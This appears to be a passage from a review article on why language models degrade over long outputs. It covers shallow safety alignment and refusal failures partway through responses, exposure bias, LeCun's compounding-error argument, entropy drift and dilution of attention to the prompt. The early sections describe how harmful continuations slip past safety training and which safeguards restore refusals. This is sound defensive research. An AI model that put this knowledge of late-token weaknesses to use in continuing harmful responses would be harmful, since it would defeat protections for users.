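The suppression that Kumar and colleagues found with standard DPO seems to contradict this. The results probably differ because Young averages over text the model itself writes, while DPO also trains on complete unsafe responses from a dataset and can directly lower the probability of their later tokens. The proof also applies less strongly to long responses to borderline questions. If a dangerous detail could first appear in the tenth paragraph, the opening does not determine whether the response is harmful, so later tokens still have a training signal.

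*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the imbalance to next-token training. It argues that early tokens produce larger updates under any training method because they influence all later predictions. The deeper effects in newer models show that this bias, if it exists, does not prevent training from affecting later tokens.

### Recognition of harm without refusal

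A model that continues an unsafe response may still contain information that the response is harmful. To look for this information, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, took the hidden marker that opens each assistant turn, where refusals normally start, and inserted it partway through responses. They then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity at the marker.

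The classifier separated harmful from harmless responses with more than 99.5% accuracy in models from several developers. In Llama 3.1 8B, activity at the marker made the two hard to tell apart right after the prompt, but easier as the response grew. Activity at the last ordinary token, without the marker, made them harder to tell apart as the response grew. So information about harmfulness is present late in a response, but it isn't clear in the model's activity during normal writing.

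Zhang and colleagues turned this into two safeguards. One inserts the marker at intervals, lets the model write up to 20 tokens, and stops the response if they contain a refusal. The other stops the response if the classifier detects harm. They tested both on harmful responses that were already 500 tokens long:

| Gemma 2 9B | Refusal rate across four sets of prompts |
|---|---|
| Ordinary continuation | 0–1.3% |
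| After training on recovery examples | 47–61% |
| Marker inserted, model continues | 79–94% |
| Marker inserted, classifier decides | 99.7–100% |

The classifier stayed close to 100% at depths of up to 2,500 tokens. It also stopped few harmless responses. On XSTest, a set of safe prompts that contain alarming words, its false alarm rate was 0.4%, compared with 6.2% for the method that lets the model continue.

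These results suggest that late failures occur mainly because the model doesn't act on the information it needs to refuse, which is still available. The classifier alone would be weak evidence, because researchers trained it to detect harm from information the model itself may not use. The other safeguard is stronger evidence because it adds no training and the model itself produces the refusal. This safeguard was less effective in a DeepSeek model, even though the classifier still worked there, so models differ in how much this information affects their behaviour.

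The experiment also supports the finding that alignment is shallow. Safety training has the most effect at the start of a response, where the marker normally appears. Inserting the marker later seems to recreate the conditions at the start, so the model can refuse at token 500 without having learned to change course partway through its own text.

### Where refusals form in reasoning and diffusion models

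Reasoning models can settle on a refusal before they finish reasoning. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, cut the written reasoning after each sentence and had the model complete the response ten times from each cut. If all ten completions end the same way, the text so far has largely settled the outcome. In a small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the outcome was often settled after the first sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with explicit safety training, it was settled more gradually. The test used 32 prompts for each model, all chosen because the outcome depended heavily on the reasoning, so other prompts may give different results.

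Some models seem likely to refuse a harmful request for most of their reasoning, but become less likely to refuse just before they answer. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to estimate from a model's internal activity how likely it was to refuse. In poorly aligned reasoning models, this estimate rose for harmful requests, stayed high through most of the reasoning, and dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. Well-aligned models had little or no drop. Cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more common.

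Safety does decline late in the output here, but the drop happens at the change from reasoning to answer and does not build up gradually with length. Yin and colleagues also found that disabling the 3% of attention heads that most strongly suppressed refusal reduced harmful responses to below 10%. As in *Any-Depth Alignment*, the model had the information it needed to refuse, but something later in the process overrode it.

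A response can also become safer toward its end. *Chain of Risk* (2026) describes some responses in which the reasoning explores unsafe details but the final answer refuses, and others in which harmless-looking reasoning leads to an unsafe answer.

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, in any order, so researchers can separate when a model chooses a token from where that token appears in the response. *Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in two such models, LLaDA and Dream, the refusal words "sorry" and "can't" appeared mostly in the first 8% of steps and the first 2% to 8% of positions.

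Timing and position both affected safety. The rate of unsafe responses from LLaDA's base model fell from 86% to 8% when Wang and colleagues fixed a refusal sentence at the start of the response before the model filled in the rest. The rate fell only to 42% when they placed the same sentence three-quarters of the way through. Part of that difference is unsurprising, because a late refusal leaves more room for unsafe text before it.

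These models often began to form a refusal while generating an unsafe response. In LLaDA's chat version, refusal words became likely at some point in 98% of unsafe responses, but the model kept one in only 4.1% of them. Wang and colleagues found that refusal words stayed likely about three times as long in safe responses. Refusals therefore form early in diffusion models too, although these models don't write from left to right. The position of the words may partly reflect English usage, since refusals in English usually open with an apology.

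### Whether ordinary long responses become unsafe

Three studies come closer to measuring where harm occurs in a response, and none finds that it builds up towards the end. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) labelled the harmful words in a collection of harmful responses and found them spread roughly evenly from beginning to end. But the collection can't show how often a response that starts out harmless turns harmful. An even spread is also almost inevitable if most sentences in a harmful response are harmful.

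*Kelp* (2025) recorded where the first harmful word appears, and 1.25% of its samples had one within the first ten tokens. Harm therefore usually begins after a harmless stretch, but this doesn't imply that the risk grows as a response continues. Ten tokens are 2% of a 500-token response, so a first harmful word placed at random would fall there about 2% of the time.

*Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023), the oldest of the three, gave the model 20 prompts that asked for insults and varied the requested length. The average toxicity score was 0.463 for requests of 100 words and 0.382 for requests of 500. Each score covers a whole response, so a few insults in a long text may count for less, and a worse ending could go unnoticed.

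*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that safety fell over many turns with a persistently hostile user, and *LongSafety* (2025) found that adding a long document weakened refusals. Neither paper tested whether safety weakens later in a single response.

No published study appears to have shown that ordinary, otherwise harmless responses become unsafe towards their end. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that late positions are less protected in many models, and this varies with the training method. A direct test would require collecting a very large number of long responses to everyday requests and checking every part for harm. If one response in 10,000 contained anything harmful, 100,000 responses would yield only about ten cases, too few to show where harm tends to occur.

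Models also tend to continue harmless text as it began, which is a reason to expect most of these responses to stay safe. A model that is 2,000 words into a gardening guide will probably keep writing about gardening, even if safety training has almost no effect on its next word.

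## The view that the model is led astray by its own mistakes

A model tends to continue a text as it began, so one mistake can lead to others. If a response gives the wrong year for a battle in its second paragraph, the model may later misdate a treaty and a coronation to match. On this view, responses get worse as they go on because the model builds on more and more of its own text, some of which is wrong.

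A model's own mistakes could lead it astray in two ways. The model might make new mistakes at a steady rate and never repair the old ones. Or each mistake might make further mistakes more likely, which is called self-conditioning. Only self-conditioning raises the per-step error rate.

### Exposure bias

The idea is older than today's language models. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term exposure bias. Its experiments used sentences of roughly 10 to 30 words and recurrent networks, an earlier design that carries a running summary of the text from word to word. When a network trained with teacher forcing produced a wrong word, the text so far could become unlike anything in its training, which made the next word less reliable too.

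The obvious remedy is to train the network on its own output. An earlier method sometimes replaced the true previous word with the network's own prediction but kept the original sentence as the target. Ranzato and colleagues point out that if the true sentence is "I took a long walk" and the network has written "I took a walk", this method trains it to write "walk" a second time. They instead let the network generate the rest of the sentence and rewarded it for how closely the result matched a human reference. This improved summaries, translations and image captions. These gains fit their diagnosis of exposure bias but don't isolate its effect, because the new method also trained the network directly on the scores used in the test.

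Reinforcement learning now applies the same remedy to language models on a large scale, because it trains them on complete responses they wrote themselves. If exposure bias causes the decline, models with a lot of this training should show less of it.

Robotics researchers had met the same problem in imitation learning, where a system learns a task from recordings of an expert. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the system to predict the expert's next action. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard example, a self-driving car that slowly drifts off the road. Recordings of a careful driver rarely show the car in a bad position. After a small steering error, the system is in a situation it has rarely seen, so it steers worse and ends up in an even less familiar one. One solution is to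 let the system drive and have the expert say what to do in the situations it gets into.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, showed that teacher forcing is a form of behaviour cloning, with tokens as the actions, which let them apply a result from imitation learning. If a model's average error per token is ε when it reads true text, its total error over T tokens of its own text lies between Tε and T²ε. The lower bound means errors don't build up, and the upper bound is the worst case.

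Arora and colleagues then measured where a real model falls between these limits. They had the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages up to a length of 512 tokens. Nobody knows the true next-token probabilities, so they used the predictions of a copy of GPT-2 with extra training on Wikipedia instead. The error at each step was the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. They compared the error on the model's own text with the error on real text of the same length, so position alone can't explain the difference.

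The total error grew almost quadratically with length. When the model always chose the most likely token, its total error was 61% higher than it would have been without build-up, according to the paper's table, or over 70% higher according to its graph. With random sampling, it was 39% higher. These increases are modest. In the worst case, the total at 512 tokens would be 512 times what it would be without build-up, and the measured total was about 1.6 or 1.7 times. If the excess grows linearly to 61%, the error at the last token is about 2.2 times what it would be on real text.

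Part of this may come from the stand-in model, which was also trained only on human text, so its predictions after strange text aren't reliable. The model's text also differed from human text in ways other than its mistakes. Always choosing the most likely token made the text extremely repetitive, with a score of 0.90 on a measure of repeated four-token sequences, against 0.19 with random sampling. Experiments that plant or remove particular errors can test the role of mistakes more directly.

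### LeCun's formula

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, turned this worry into a much stronger claim. He presented it in March 2023 at a New York University debate, the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness' *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*. The slides of LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, picture all possible responses as a branching tree in which the correct ones form a small part. If each token has a probability e of leaving that part, a response of n tokens is correct with probability

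P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

LeCun concluded that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)" and proposed systems that use a model of the world to plan their output. In a post reproduced in *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he added that training from human feedback may reduce e but doesn't remove the exponential fall. He was still calling auto-regressive LLMs "doomed" at a seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

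This is the formula for whole-response success introduced earlier, and the arithmetic is correct. A 10,000-token response has at least an even chance of being right only if e is no higher than about 0.007%, or one token in 14,400.

The argument assumes that errors are independent, with the same probability at every token, and that the model never corrects an error. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) points out that LeCun himself called the first a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

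The result depends heavily on the second assumption. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes an alternative in which a response can return to course after leaving it. Suppose the chance of leaving is 1% at each step and the chance of returning is 10%. After 1,000 steps, only about 0.004% of responses will never have gone off course, as in LeCun's formula, but about 91% will be on course. The 91% is the relevant figure for a reader who needs only the right answer at the end, not a flawless text.

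Because e is constant, the formula also doesn't predict that new mistakes become more common. Under the formula, later text gets worse only if it depends on an earlier mistake, as when a wrong total carries through a long calculation. Yang and colleagues studied summaries, using a program to check each claim separately against the source document. Persistence could lower those scores only where one false claim led to another, so the decline in the summaries must have another cause, such as self-conditioning.

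### Entropy in model-written text

Another line of research measures whether a model's text drifts away from human text, without judging whether any claim is true. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compare two averages at each step t:

Log loss: L(t) = average of −log P(human token t | human text before it)

Entropy: H(t) = average of −log P(model token t | model text before it)

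Log loss measures how badly the model predicts human text. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is while writing its own. If it spreads its probability evenly over 10 possible next tokens, the entropy is about 2.3, and over 50 it is about 3.9. A model is entropy calibrated if its average entropy matches its average log loss. If entropy rises above log loss, the model is more uncertain about its own text than its performance on human text justifies.

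Braverman, Chen and colleagues first reported this gap in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019). They expressed both averages as an effective number of choices for the next word. For GPT-2, the number was 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on long stretches of the model's own text. It also rose for the three other models they tested, though for one only from 28.1 to 34.7.

They also proved a limit on the gap. As Cao and colleagues restate it, if a model's predictions differ from the true distribution by an average KL divergence of ε per step, entropy and log loss at step t can differ by as much as

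ε + √(εt)

With ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.11 at the first token, 1.01 at token 100 and 3.17 at token 1,000. The original result has larger constants, so these numbers show only how the limit grows. In the original version, the limit for the same ε passes the highest possible entropy after about 50 tokens, and from then on it rules nothing out. A model can therefore be very accurate one token at a time and still drift badly over a long text. The proof doesn't show that it will, so researchers have to measure the drift.

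Cao and colleagues did this with four families of models, from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Most experiments used base models, which are pre-trained but not trained to follow instructions. Each model continued Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems, with 5,000 examples of each. It started from 128 tokens of human text and wrote up to 1,024 tokens.

Entropy kept rising in the models' own text, while their log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly over the same positions. This is some of the best evidence for the view that models are led astray by their own output, because greater length alone did not make prediction harder.

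### Why larger models drift almost as much

In prose, larger models drifted only slightly less than smaller ones. Cao and colleagues fitted a curve in which the gap between entropy and log loss is proportional to model size raised to a power, called the scaling exponent. With an exponent of −0.10, making a model ten times larger shrinks the gap by only about 21%, and shrinking the gap tenfold takes a model 10¹⁰ times larger.

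One explanation for the decline involves rare tokens. Language contains a huge number of words and names that seldom occur, and a model has to give each of them some probability. It therefore occasionally picks one that it saw only once in training. The text then contains something unfamiliar, and the model can't continue it well.

Their simplified version of this account works as follows:

1. The model learns from m tokens. The frequency of the i-th most common token is proportional to 1/iᵅ, so a small α means many rare tokens.
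2. When writing, it picks tokens at random in proportion to how often it saw them.
3. If it picks a token it saw only once, it derails and writes with much higher entropy from then on.
4. The chance of derailing at each step is proportional to m^(1/α − 1).

When α is close to 1, as in ordinary prose, the exponent in the last step is close to zero, so the chance of derailing falls slowly as data grows. More data makes known tokens more familiar to the model but also introduces new rare ones. Program code is more repetitive and has a larger α, so the chance of derailing should fall faster.

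| | α | Predicted scaling exponent | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Short stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Programming solutions | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

The older models are Llama 2 and Pythia, and the newer ones are Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. At the newer models' exponents, a tenfold improvement would take about 50 million times the scale for prose and about 700 times for code. Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer families do better because their developers used cleaner and less varied data at the end of pre-training, but most developers don't publish enough detail to check this.

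The simplified model uses LeCun's formula and adds a cause of derailment, which is picking a rare token. If the chance of picking one at each step is q, the chance of reaching step t without derailing is (1 − q)ᵗ. Once derailed, the simplified model never recovers. It also gives a reason why q might stay almost the same as language models grow, which LeCun's argument lacks. But the evidence for it is indirect. Its predictions roughly match the measurements for three kinds of text, which doesn't show that particular responses went wrong at a rare token. The theory also concerns the amount of training data, while the experiments varied model size.

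### How far the entropy results apply to chatbots

The experiments differed from ordinary use in several ways. They stopped at 1,024 tokens, or about 750 words, while many of the responses discussed earlier are far longer. The models could also pick any token, however unlikely. Most products avoid this by excluding very unlikely tokens or by lowering the "temperature", a setting that shifts probability towards more likely tokens. In the experiments, lowering the temperature reduced the entropy but made the model's probabilities fit human text less well.

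Training models to follow instructions had a similar effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 2, and the largest models ended up with entropy that was too low. Text with too little entropy tends to be repetitive, which may be related to the repetition that Wu and colleagues found in long outputs. Llama 3's gap seemed to grow instead, but Cao and colleagues suspect a technical fault in how they ran the model. These comparisons average over the whole response, so they don't show whether entropy rises or falls as a response goes on in models trained to follow instructions.

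*LLM Probability Concentration* found that the number of likely next tokens shrinks as a response continues, even in models that have not had alignment training. This appears to contradict the rising entropy in base models. Differences in sampling could explain the conflict, because a study that excluded the least likely tokens would also exclude the ones that Cao and colleagues blame for the drift.

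Higher entropy also isn't the same as more errors. Cao and colleagues measured quality with MAUVE, a score for how closely a collection of model-written text resembles human text, and the score fell when entropy was too high or too low. The high-entropy samples were obviously broken, and one included the phrase "Kiwi tossed with autoimmune syrups". The incorrect claims in a chatbot's summary are usually fluent, so this kind of rise in entropy doesn't explain them.

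Cao and colleagues proved that it is possible in principle to remove the gap without making the model worse at predicting human text. Their procedure estimates how uncertain the model would become after each possible next token, and makes tokens that lead to high uncertainty less likely. The proof assumes that another model can learn to make these estimates accurately. The procedure is far too slow to use, since it needs a separate predictor for every token in the vocabulary at every step. But the corrected model would still write one token at a time, so writing that way doesn't make this kind of drift unavoidable.

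### When next-token training makes errors grow with length

Two theoretical papers address the question more generally. In both, the answer depends on whether the model class contains the true distribution. The model class is the set of all models that training could produce, which for a neural network means one model for every possible setting of its parameters. It contains the true distribution if one of those models exactly reproduces the process that generated the training texts.

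*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that, under some conditions, next-token training need not get worse with length. This is because the log loss of a whole text is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so a model that learns to predict single tokens also learns the probabilities of whole texts. Small errors can build up more in a longer response, but longer training texts also make it easier to tell a slightly wrong model from the right one, and the two effects cancel out.

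For example, suppose training selects a model from a class of one million, using 10,000 texts. The version of the result in Rohatgi and colleagues guarantees, with 99% probability, that the trained model's average score is at most about 0.06 below that of the true distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee is the same for responses of 100 tokens and 100,000. The score is for the whole response, so the average score could be the chance that an entire proof is correct.

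Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. The trained system did no worse on longer tasks, and in the game it did slightly better. In a simplified test with language models, length again had little effect, though the results were less clear.

The guarantee doesn't cover responses longer than the training texts. It also requires more data for a richer class, and language with many rare words and facts may need a very rich one, so the theorem is compatible with the slow improvement that Cao and colleagues measured.

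The guarantee fails if the class doesn't contain the true distribution. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the error, measured as the squared Hellinger distance (which is zero when two distributions are identical), can then grow in proportion to the length H. When the best model in the class has an error of ε², next-token training can pick one whose error is on the order of ε²H, up to the maximum possible error.

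An invented example shows how training can favor the worse model. Suppose that every training text has 1,000 tokens and that one text in 10,000 is unusual. Model A predicts ordinary texts perfectly but has a log loss of 1 unit per token on the unusual ones, which averages 0.1 units per text. Model B is very slightly wrong about every token of every text, and its loss is 0.09 units per text. Training favors B because its loss is lower, but A would go wrong in only about one response in 10,000, while B's small errors affect every response. If all the texts were ten times as long, training would still favor B. A would fail no more often, but B would have ten times as many tokens over which to drift.

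Both of these models write one token at a time, so the problem comes from how training chooses between them. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any training method that adds up a separate loss for each token has the same weakness in the worst case. Another method avoids it but takes too much computing to be practical. They also show that if a standard assumption in cryptography holds, no fast method can do much better, even for a simple type of model.

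This supports part of LeCun's case because errors can grow with length for reasons that are hard to fix, but it doesn't show that they must. Ordinary training avoids the problem if the model class comes close to the true distribution by a stricter measure of distance. Nobody knows how close real language models come, but Rohatgi and colleagues consider an imperfect fit likely when a model of limited size has to represent all the text on the internet.

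### Replies to LeCun

Most replies to LeCun attack one of his two assumptions. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* argues that models can correct themselves. When a model writes out its reasoning, it can reach a wrong answer and then revise it, so the chance of a wrong final answer can go down as well as up. This shows that the assumption of no correction is false in general, but it doesn't show how often models recover. Miranda proposes measuring how success falls with length in systems that check each step with a program such as the proof checker Lean, to see whether LeCun's formula or one that allows for recovery fits better, but gives no results.

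Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the idea that every token carries the same risk. In their two-rate model, only a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical steps, depend on distant context and are likely to go wrong. The rest follow from grammar and nearby words. With k key tokens in a response of n tokens,

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

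Arbuzov and colleagues expect e_non to approach zero as the context grows, which leaves k as the number that matters. Everything then depends on how fast k grows with the length of the response. The table assumes that a key token is wrong 1% of the time and that other tokens are never wrong:

| Growth of key tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share (k = 9% of n) | 40% | 0.01% | about 0% |
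| Square root (k = √n) | 73% | 37% | 4% |
| Logarithmic (k = 10 × ln n) | 50% | 40% | 31% |
| Stops growing (k = 50) | 61% | 61% | 61% |

If key tokens are a fixed share of the text, the chance of success still falls exponentially with length, as LeCun predicted, only more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that the number of key tokens, k, grows more slowly than the text, because even a book involves only a limited number of critical decisions. But they rely on a measurement by Fang and colleagues, who found that about 9% of tokens in natural text are much easier to predict with a long context than with a short one. This doesn't show that the share gets smaller in longer texts. The tokens that need distant context when a model reads human text also may not be the ones that models get wrong when they write.

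The other evidence Arbuzov and colleagues give is no more decisive. They cite a method that compresses the text a model has to look back at by 99% and loses less than 1.5% in accuracy. This shows that models can work from a compact record of earlier text, but it is little evidence of how many decisions in a new response could go wrong. Taking the most common of several answers can raise scores even if errors build up uniformly. If 30% of attempts are right and the wrong ones are scattered over many different answers, the right answer is still the most common. So the 17.9 percentage points this technique added on a set of school mathematics problems don't rule out a uniform buildup of errors, although Arbuzov and colleagues argue that they do. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

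A second paper, *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026), argues that even among key tokens, most are easy, and that reliability depends on the number of hard decisions. It also argues that failures within a particular kind of work, such as contract review, fall into a few recurring types that developers can fix one by one.

The data on recurring types of error are extensive but hard to interpret. In one set of programming problems, two types made up 86.35% of failures across 14 models. One of the two is AssertionError, which in a test of this kind usually means only that the program gave a wrong result. Many different mistakes can produce it, so the counts don't necessarily support the larger idea that failures share causes. The paper distinguishes the labels that researchers choose from the underlying causes, which nobody has observed directly.

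No direct data show what share of decisions are hard. Catalogues of errors list the kinds of mistakes models make, but not how many decisions carried a serious risk of error. The 2026 paper therefore leaves this share as an unknown in its equations. It also assumes, without proof, that the number of known failure types grows with the logarithm of the number of failures observed.

Arbuzov and colleagues' re-examination of earlier experiments is more useful. In several well-known cases of steep decline, success fell as the number of facts to combine or the size of the problem grew, and not simply as the number of tokens did. This fits common experience, since a page of boilerplate is less likely to contain mistakes than a page of new calculations. But in many long tasks, the number of hard decisions grows along with the text. Planning a route through ten times as many cities gives the model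 about ten times as many chances to make a mistake. Arbuzov and colleagues concede that reliability remains hard to achieve in such cases. If the hard decisions also tend to come late, they would explain why quality falls toward the end, even if earlier mistakes had no effect on later text.

Real declines can also be steeper than LeCun's formula predicts, as in GPT-4o's results on the route-listing task described earlier. The longer prompt may be partly responsible, but a counterargument that only makes the predicted decline gentler can't explain these results.

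*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) derives a different curve. It starts from the idea that a model's attention is always slightly off and that these small inaccuracies add up over the context. In one simple case of its formula, accuracy on a task of complexity c is

a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

where r sets how quickly accuracy falls. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at c = 50, 63% at c = 100 and 22% at c = 200. An exponential curve through the same middle point would give 80% and 40% at the other two. Performance therefore stays high for longer and then drops more sharply. The inaccuracies in this account arise inside the model's calculations, so they can build up even if every word written so far is correct.

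## The view that attention is spread over too much text

On this view, as a response gets longer, the model's attention is spread over more text, so the user's instructions and source material have less influence on each new token. This could make mistakes more common toward the end even if everything before them is correct.

### How the prompt loses its share

The function that turns relevance scores into attention weights is called softmax. If the N tokens so far have scores s₁ to s_N, the weight on token i is

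wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_N)]

Each new token adds a positive term to the softmax denominator, so even an irrelevant token reduces the weight on all the others. If all attention scores are equal, a prompt of P tokens gets P/(P + t) of the attention after t tokens of output. A 200-token prompt would get half of the attention after 200 tokens of output and 2% after 9,800.

Trained models give some tokens higher attention scores than others. Suppose one token in the prompt matters and scores 8 points above every other token. With N tokens in total, its weight is e⁸/(e⁸ + N − 1), where e⁸ is about 2,981.

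| Tokens in the text | Weight with a lead of 8 | Lead needed for a weight of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 10.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 12.6 |

Every tenfold increase in length requires the relevant token's lead in score to grow by another 2.3 points, the natural logarithm of 10. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, prove a more general version in which the irrelevant tokens have random scores. If the relevant token's score stays fixed, its weight falls to zero as the text grows. To keep the weight steady, the lead must grow with the logarithm of the length. Logarithms grow slowly, so a model could learn to provide that lead, but a model trained on short texts has had no reason to learn the larger leads that longer texts require.

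The equal-score formula also suggests that dilution should matter most when the prompt is short and the output is long. In the skyscraper task of Wu and colleagues, the output is at least 16,000 tokens, so the short prompt's share of attention would become very small. In the summary study by Yang, Yoon and colleagues, models read 7,000-token articles and wrote roughly 1,200 tokens at most. The article's share would fall only to about 85%, which seems too little to explain the weaker endings.

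### Losing control of sentiment and topic

In *LaPA²*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) study prefixes, the short pieces of text (such as "Very positive:") or learned vectors that developers put before a prompt to control the output. To find how fast dilution reduces the attention to a prefix, they assume that attention scores are identically distributed for all tokens, whether or not they belong to the prefix. The prefix's expected share of attention is then its length divided by the total length.

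Since this assumption is unrealistic, they also give a weaker one. If the average of exp(score) over the prefix is at most C times the average over the other tokens, the prefix's share is at most

C × l_pre / (C × l_pre + l − l_pre)

where l_pre is the length of the prefix and l is the total length. This limit also shrinks like 1/l in the end, but a large C delays the fall. With a three-token prefix and a C of 1,000, the limit is still 75% when the other text is 1,000 tokens long.

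In GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters, measured attention to the prefix closely followed a curve of this kind. Yang, Chen and colleagues then split its outputs into halves and had a classifier judge how well each half matched the requested sentiment or topic:

| Length of output | Sentiment, first half | Sentiment, second half | Topic, first half | Topic, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
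| 256 tokens | 94.3% | 91.8% | 93.5% | 86.1% |
| 512 tokens | 92.5% | 74.9% | 88.2% | 74.9% |

This is direct evidence that control weakens within a single output while attention to the prefix falls. Larger models mostly didn't show the same pattern in a related test, which used three prefix methods to steer three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters away from toxic text as they continued toxic openings. In eight of the nine combinations of model and method, average toxicity was about the same at 512 tokens as at 64, or lower. In the ninth, it rose from 22 to 43 on a 100-point scale. The other eight results don't rule out dilution, because the toxic opening also loses attention as the text grows, which could offset the weakening of the prefix.

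### The conditional no-hair theorem

In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) examines how much a language model retains of its prompt. The title refers to the "no-hair" theorem in physics, which says that a black hole keeps only a few properties of the matter that formed it, such as its mass. Xiang gives a model two different prompts, follows both with the same text, and compares the model's hidden states, the vectors of numbers it computes at each token. Because the later text is identical, any difference must come from the prompts.

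The theorem applies to models with a fixed number of layers that use softmax attention over the whole text. The attention scores must stay below a fixed limit, which the design of most current models ensures. The model's activations also mustn't come too close to zero before normalisation, the step that rescales them. Xiang checked this last condition on sample texts but could not prove it for all texts. Under these conditions, the difference in the final layer after t tokens is at most

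C × P × (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

where P is the length of the longer prompt, L is the number of layers and C is a constant that depends on the model. The 1/t comes from dilution. The logarithm appears because information can also travel indirectly, when later tokens take it up from the prompt and pass it on. As t grows, the whole expression goes to zero.

The model's probabilities for the next token become alike at the same rate. So if two prompts have led to the same text, which one the user wrote eventually makes almost no difference. The theorem is "conditional" because it applies only when the two texts are the same. In normal use, a prompt also shapes the text, and the text then influences what follows.

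The theorem gives no useful limit for responses of realistic length. In the early layers of the trained model Pythia-160M, the highest and lowest scores at one position typically differ by 17 or 18 points. The limit is informative only when t is much larger than P times e raised to that difference. For a 30-token prompt, t would have to be well over 700 million tokens.

Xiang therefore measured the decay separately, in Pythia and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and over texts of up to 2,048 tokens. Beyond the first layers, the part of the difference shared across continuations fell roughly as t^(−α), with α between about 0.55 and 0.7. At α = 0.6, about a quarter of it remains when the text becomes ten times as long, compared with a tenth under pure dilution. Untrained models had a lower α, so training made the prompt's influence fade faster.

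To test whether dilution causes this decay, Xiang raised the prompt's attention scores as the text grew, by just enough to cancel dilution if attention were uniform. This lowered α from 0.65 to 0.25 in a deep layer of Pythia-160M, while an equally strong boost to the start of the later text lowered it only to 0.53. This is good evidence that dilution contributes to the decay, because the experiment changed attention directly.

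Sentence order also matters, as well as the number of tokens. When the later text consisted of sentences in random order, the deep layers of trained models kept information about the prompt for longer than they did with coherent text of the same length. Xiang suggests that coherent text gives the model more relevant recent material to attend to, but did not test this.

### When a fading prompt does harm

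*Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) measured the same kind of fading in the output probabilities. It kept a text fixed, changed the prompt and compared the probabilities of each token. Changing how the prompt framed the text made a clear difference at first, but the fitted gap fell from about 0.04 to a floor of about 0.002 as the text grew.

This fading can happen even in an ideal model. After three paragraphs of French, an instruction to write in French adds little that the text doesn't already show, so the model would depend on it less. When Xiang let models write freely, a simple classifier could still identify the prompt's language from the text around token 512 with 81% to 84% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The language lasted because each French sentence made another one more likely. The classifier could no longer identify small details, wording or genre.

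Dilution should therefore do the most harm when a response needs something from the prompt that it hasn't used yet, such as the instruction to put an aerial gym on floor 34. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, found a similar difference between kinds of instruction. Three models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, received a writing task with a formatting rule, followed by a second task such as a mathematics problem. Compliance fell most for rules about the end of the response, including a drop of 50 percentage points for a required closing phrase in DeepSeek-V3.1. Compliance with rules such as avoiding certain words was largely unaffected.

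The test had only six prompts for each kind of rule, so the exact figures are uncertain. The second task also made the closing-phrase rule ambiguous. A model that put the phrase at the end of its essay and then solved the mathematics problem would fail, even though it had remembered the instruction.

### System prompts in long conversations

The idea that fading attention weakens instructions became prominent through research on conversations. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other. Each had its own system prompt, an instruction that developers place before the conversation, such as "Always reply in French". After each round, the researchers asked one of the chatbots a test question and used a program to check whether the answer still followed its instruction.

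Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B followed its system prompt less and less within eight rounds. It also began to follow the instruction given to the chatbot it was talking with, which was reflected only in that chatbot's messages. This suggests that the content of the messages affected the model, not just their length.

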